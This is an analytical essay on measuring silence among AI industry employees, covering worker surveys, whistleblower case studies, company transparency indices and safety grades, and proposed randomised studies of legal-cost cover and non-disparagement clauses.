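The obvious way to find out about abandoned research is to ask the people who might have done it. The most alarming figures come from a Movchan Agency survey, which Mousicos (2026) reported in October in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

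The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the result does not show that 82% of respondents have hidden a safety problem. Someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. The question was also about meetings, and a person who stays quiet in a meeting can still publish. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the safety staff of frontier developers, so the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

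*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better documented survey, but it covers what researchers thought about AI rather than whether they felt free to say it. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

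Its results still suggest another explanation for silence. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, so the most likely reason that most researchers publish nothing on the subject may be that they worry more about something else. However, opinions may have changed since 2024, and people who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looks at people who did speak up. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of the cases. Whistleblowing harmed people's career prospects in 43% to 57% of the cases, and four of the thirty received death threats. These figures give a reasonable idea of what can happen to a whistleblower, but not of how many people stayed silent. Those who stayed silent may have been more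 frightened or had weaker evidence.

Counting dismissals also misses some of what people fear. An AI company insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected that using the official reporting channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences, like no longer being given interesting work, leave far less evidence than a dismissal.

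AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, has designed a survey that comes closer to the right question. Working with Coventry University, it asks staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI tries to detect impostors by asking about industry trivia that only an insider should know. It plans to publish a report.

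Frightened people may still not trust the survey. AIWI promises on the survey's page that it collects no metadata, but further down it says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch false responses. Both statements may be true if the metadata cannot identify anyone, but a nervous employee who notices the discrepancy might close the page.

For *"Prestige Tax"*, James-Hartree (2026) invited junior safety researchers to take a four-minute survey. The invitation said that silence in their field "likely functions as a significant information bottleneck". People who agree with that have more reason to respond, which could skew the results.

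Even a count of actual disclosures is hard to interpret. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, while the six named whistleblowers it had studied came forward over several years. The increase could mean more people are willing to speak or fewer are willing to use their names. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI.

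Employees can stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research that identifies workplace culture as the reason engineers don't act on risks they recognise. An engineer may say nothing because they have no time to pursue a concern and it is nobody's job to hear it.

### Scoring what companies disclose

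The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measurement of developers' openness, scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen to about 41.

The 17-point fall can't be read as an equal rise in secrecy, because the index also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the team made several indicators harder to satisfy that year. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. The researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves, and these scored considerably lower than companies that prepared their own transparency reports.

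The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method. In 2024 the index began asking companies for reports, and the companies it scored that year disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is a real increase in openness, but the index's requests caused some of it.

Some of the later decline is also real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of indicators cannot explain that. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

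The companies tended to publish safety test results without enough detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a good score reflects a safer model or one trained on the questions.

IBM scored 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Under the 1981 theory, they would have kept disclosing to avoid looking worse than IBM. Either their customers don't mind them disclosing less, or disclosure harms them more than it harms IBM, which sells mainly to businesses.

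Indices that score written policies also don't measure whether employees would feel safe using the reporting channels those policies describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for a strong "speak-up culture", mainly because its framework said that employees could report concerns anonymously and had protection from retaliation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, tries to judge companies' practices as well as their policies. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents and news reports until 3 June and sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies.

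| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because safer companies are more willing to answer questions, as the disclosure theory predicts. But answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers more to credit. The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

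The index's publisher campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy rather than openness. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify.

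One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the institute the year before, so her selection is hard to reconcile with the institute's statement that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this possible conflict affected OpenAI's result. OpenAI still came second, so any bias against it did not push it far down the list.

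The index is most useful where it compares a company's promises with its conduct. It found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which a score based only on the policy would have missed.

### Fear and openness in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 suggests openness rather than silence. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, employees at several developers discussed how to organise, and some urged senior executives to pause development. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

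These employees were willing to disagree with their bosses. But many met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, so they may have felt freer to speak to management than to the public. The article also appeared before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that staff would now have to guess which outside contacts were allowed.

Google DeepMind's staff have petitioned against a non-disparagement clause that applies even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, citing a November Washington Post report, said that Google did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun removing it from new contracts, but had not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee argued that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people".

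The decision rule supports the employee's point. A former researcher who believes there is a 1% chance of losing $1 million should value a written release at $10,000, even if Google's assurance is sincere. Google may just have been slow to update its paperwork, but it would give up very little by releasing everyone if it really has no plans to use the clause.

Outside evaluators have gained access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up any right to approve METR's report on their internal agents, although METR acknowledged leaving out some redacted details and unflattering claims. More companies also answer the Future of Life Institute's survey now than when it began. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that this "shows that they care", but companies may also have learned that refusing lowers their grade in the institute's index. This year xAI did not answer, for the first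 time since the index began.

### How companies can disclose more while critics say less

A company can become more transparent while its critics, who decide separately what to reveal, become more afraid to speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company knows 100 important facts about its model's safety. One year it publishes 30, and critics reveal another 20. The next year it publishes 40, but frightened critics reveal only 5 more. The public then knows 45 facts instead of 50, even though the company published a third more.

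The lost facts are also likely to be the more embarrassing ones, because a company has less reason to reveal those itself. An index of company disclosure would record an improvement despite this loss.

New disclosure rules can make things harder for critics. Under SB 53, a researcher who accuses a company of ignoring its own safety framework is also accusing it of breaking the law, which makes the criticism more useful to the public but also more threatening to the company.

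Giving evaluators deeper access can have a similar side effect. If more outsiders know a company's secrets, the company has more reason to police its staff's conversations with them, and once an official channel exists, it can treat any other contact as a breach. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 would fit this explanation. It told the public that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it prepared to admit embedded evaluators. At the same time, it dismissed researchers who said this was partly because of how they had talked to outsiders. But a serious leak could explain the dismissals instead.

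### A study that could separate the causes

Research can become less open because companies punish critics, because competition is fiercer, or because published details would help attackers. Comparing the number of papers before and after a famous dismissal or lawsuit would not separate these causes, but random assignment by lottery could.

A foundation could offer to pay the legal costs of AI safety research for two years. It would recruit about 340 small groups and independent researchers, perhaps by emailing authors as O'Donovan and colleagues did. Before the draw, each applicant would confidentially list the projects they would like to do and say which ones might anger a company, so that there would be a record even of projects that never began.

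Half the applicants, chosen at random, would get the cover. Competition and security concerns would affect both halves equally, so if the covered half completed more of the risky projects, it would probably be because they were less afraid of legal costs. If the true completion rates were 55% with cover and 40% without, a study with 170 applicants in each half would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

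The harmless projects on the lists would provide a check. If the covered applicants also completed more of those, the foundation's support was probably helping in some other way, for example by impressing other funders. The organisers would also have to protect the lists carefully, because a company in a lawsuit could subpoena them and learn exactly what its critics were planning.

This study would measure only the fear of legal bills. To measure how much the fear of suspension matters, a willing company could run a second lottery that guaranteed some researchers an account for safety testing.

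Google may have accidentally created a useful comparison when it dropped the non-disparagement clause for new DeepMind researchers. Those hired shortly before and after the change face the same competitive pressure and rules on secrets, so if the earlier group holds back more criticism, the clause is a likely reason. The comparison should include only people hired within a few months of the change, because otherwise the group without the clause would be newer to the company and know less. Even then, it might miss much of the effect, since the clause matters most to people who have left.

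Employees may not answer honestly if they think the company could identify them. The researchers could give half the staff a list of four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same list plus "I have held back a safety concern because I feared the consequences". If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% have held back a concern. Nobody can tell whether a particular person is among them unless that person answers zero or five. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs hundreds of respondents, which makes it feasible at a large company but not at a three-person watchdog.
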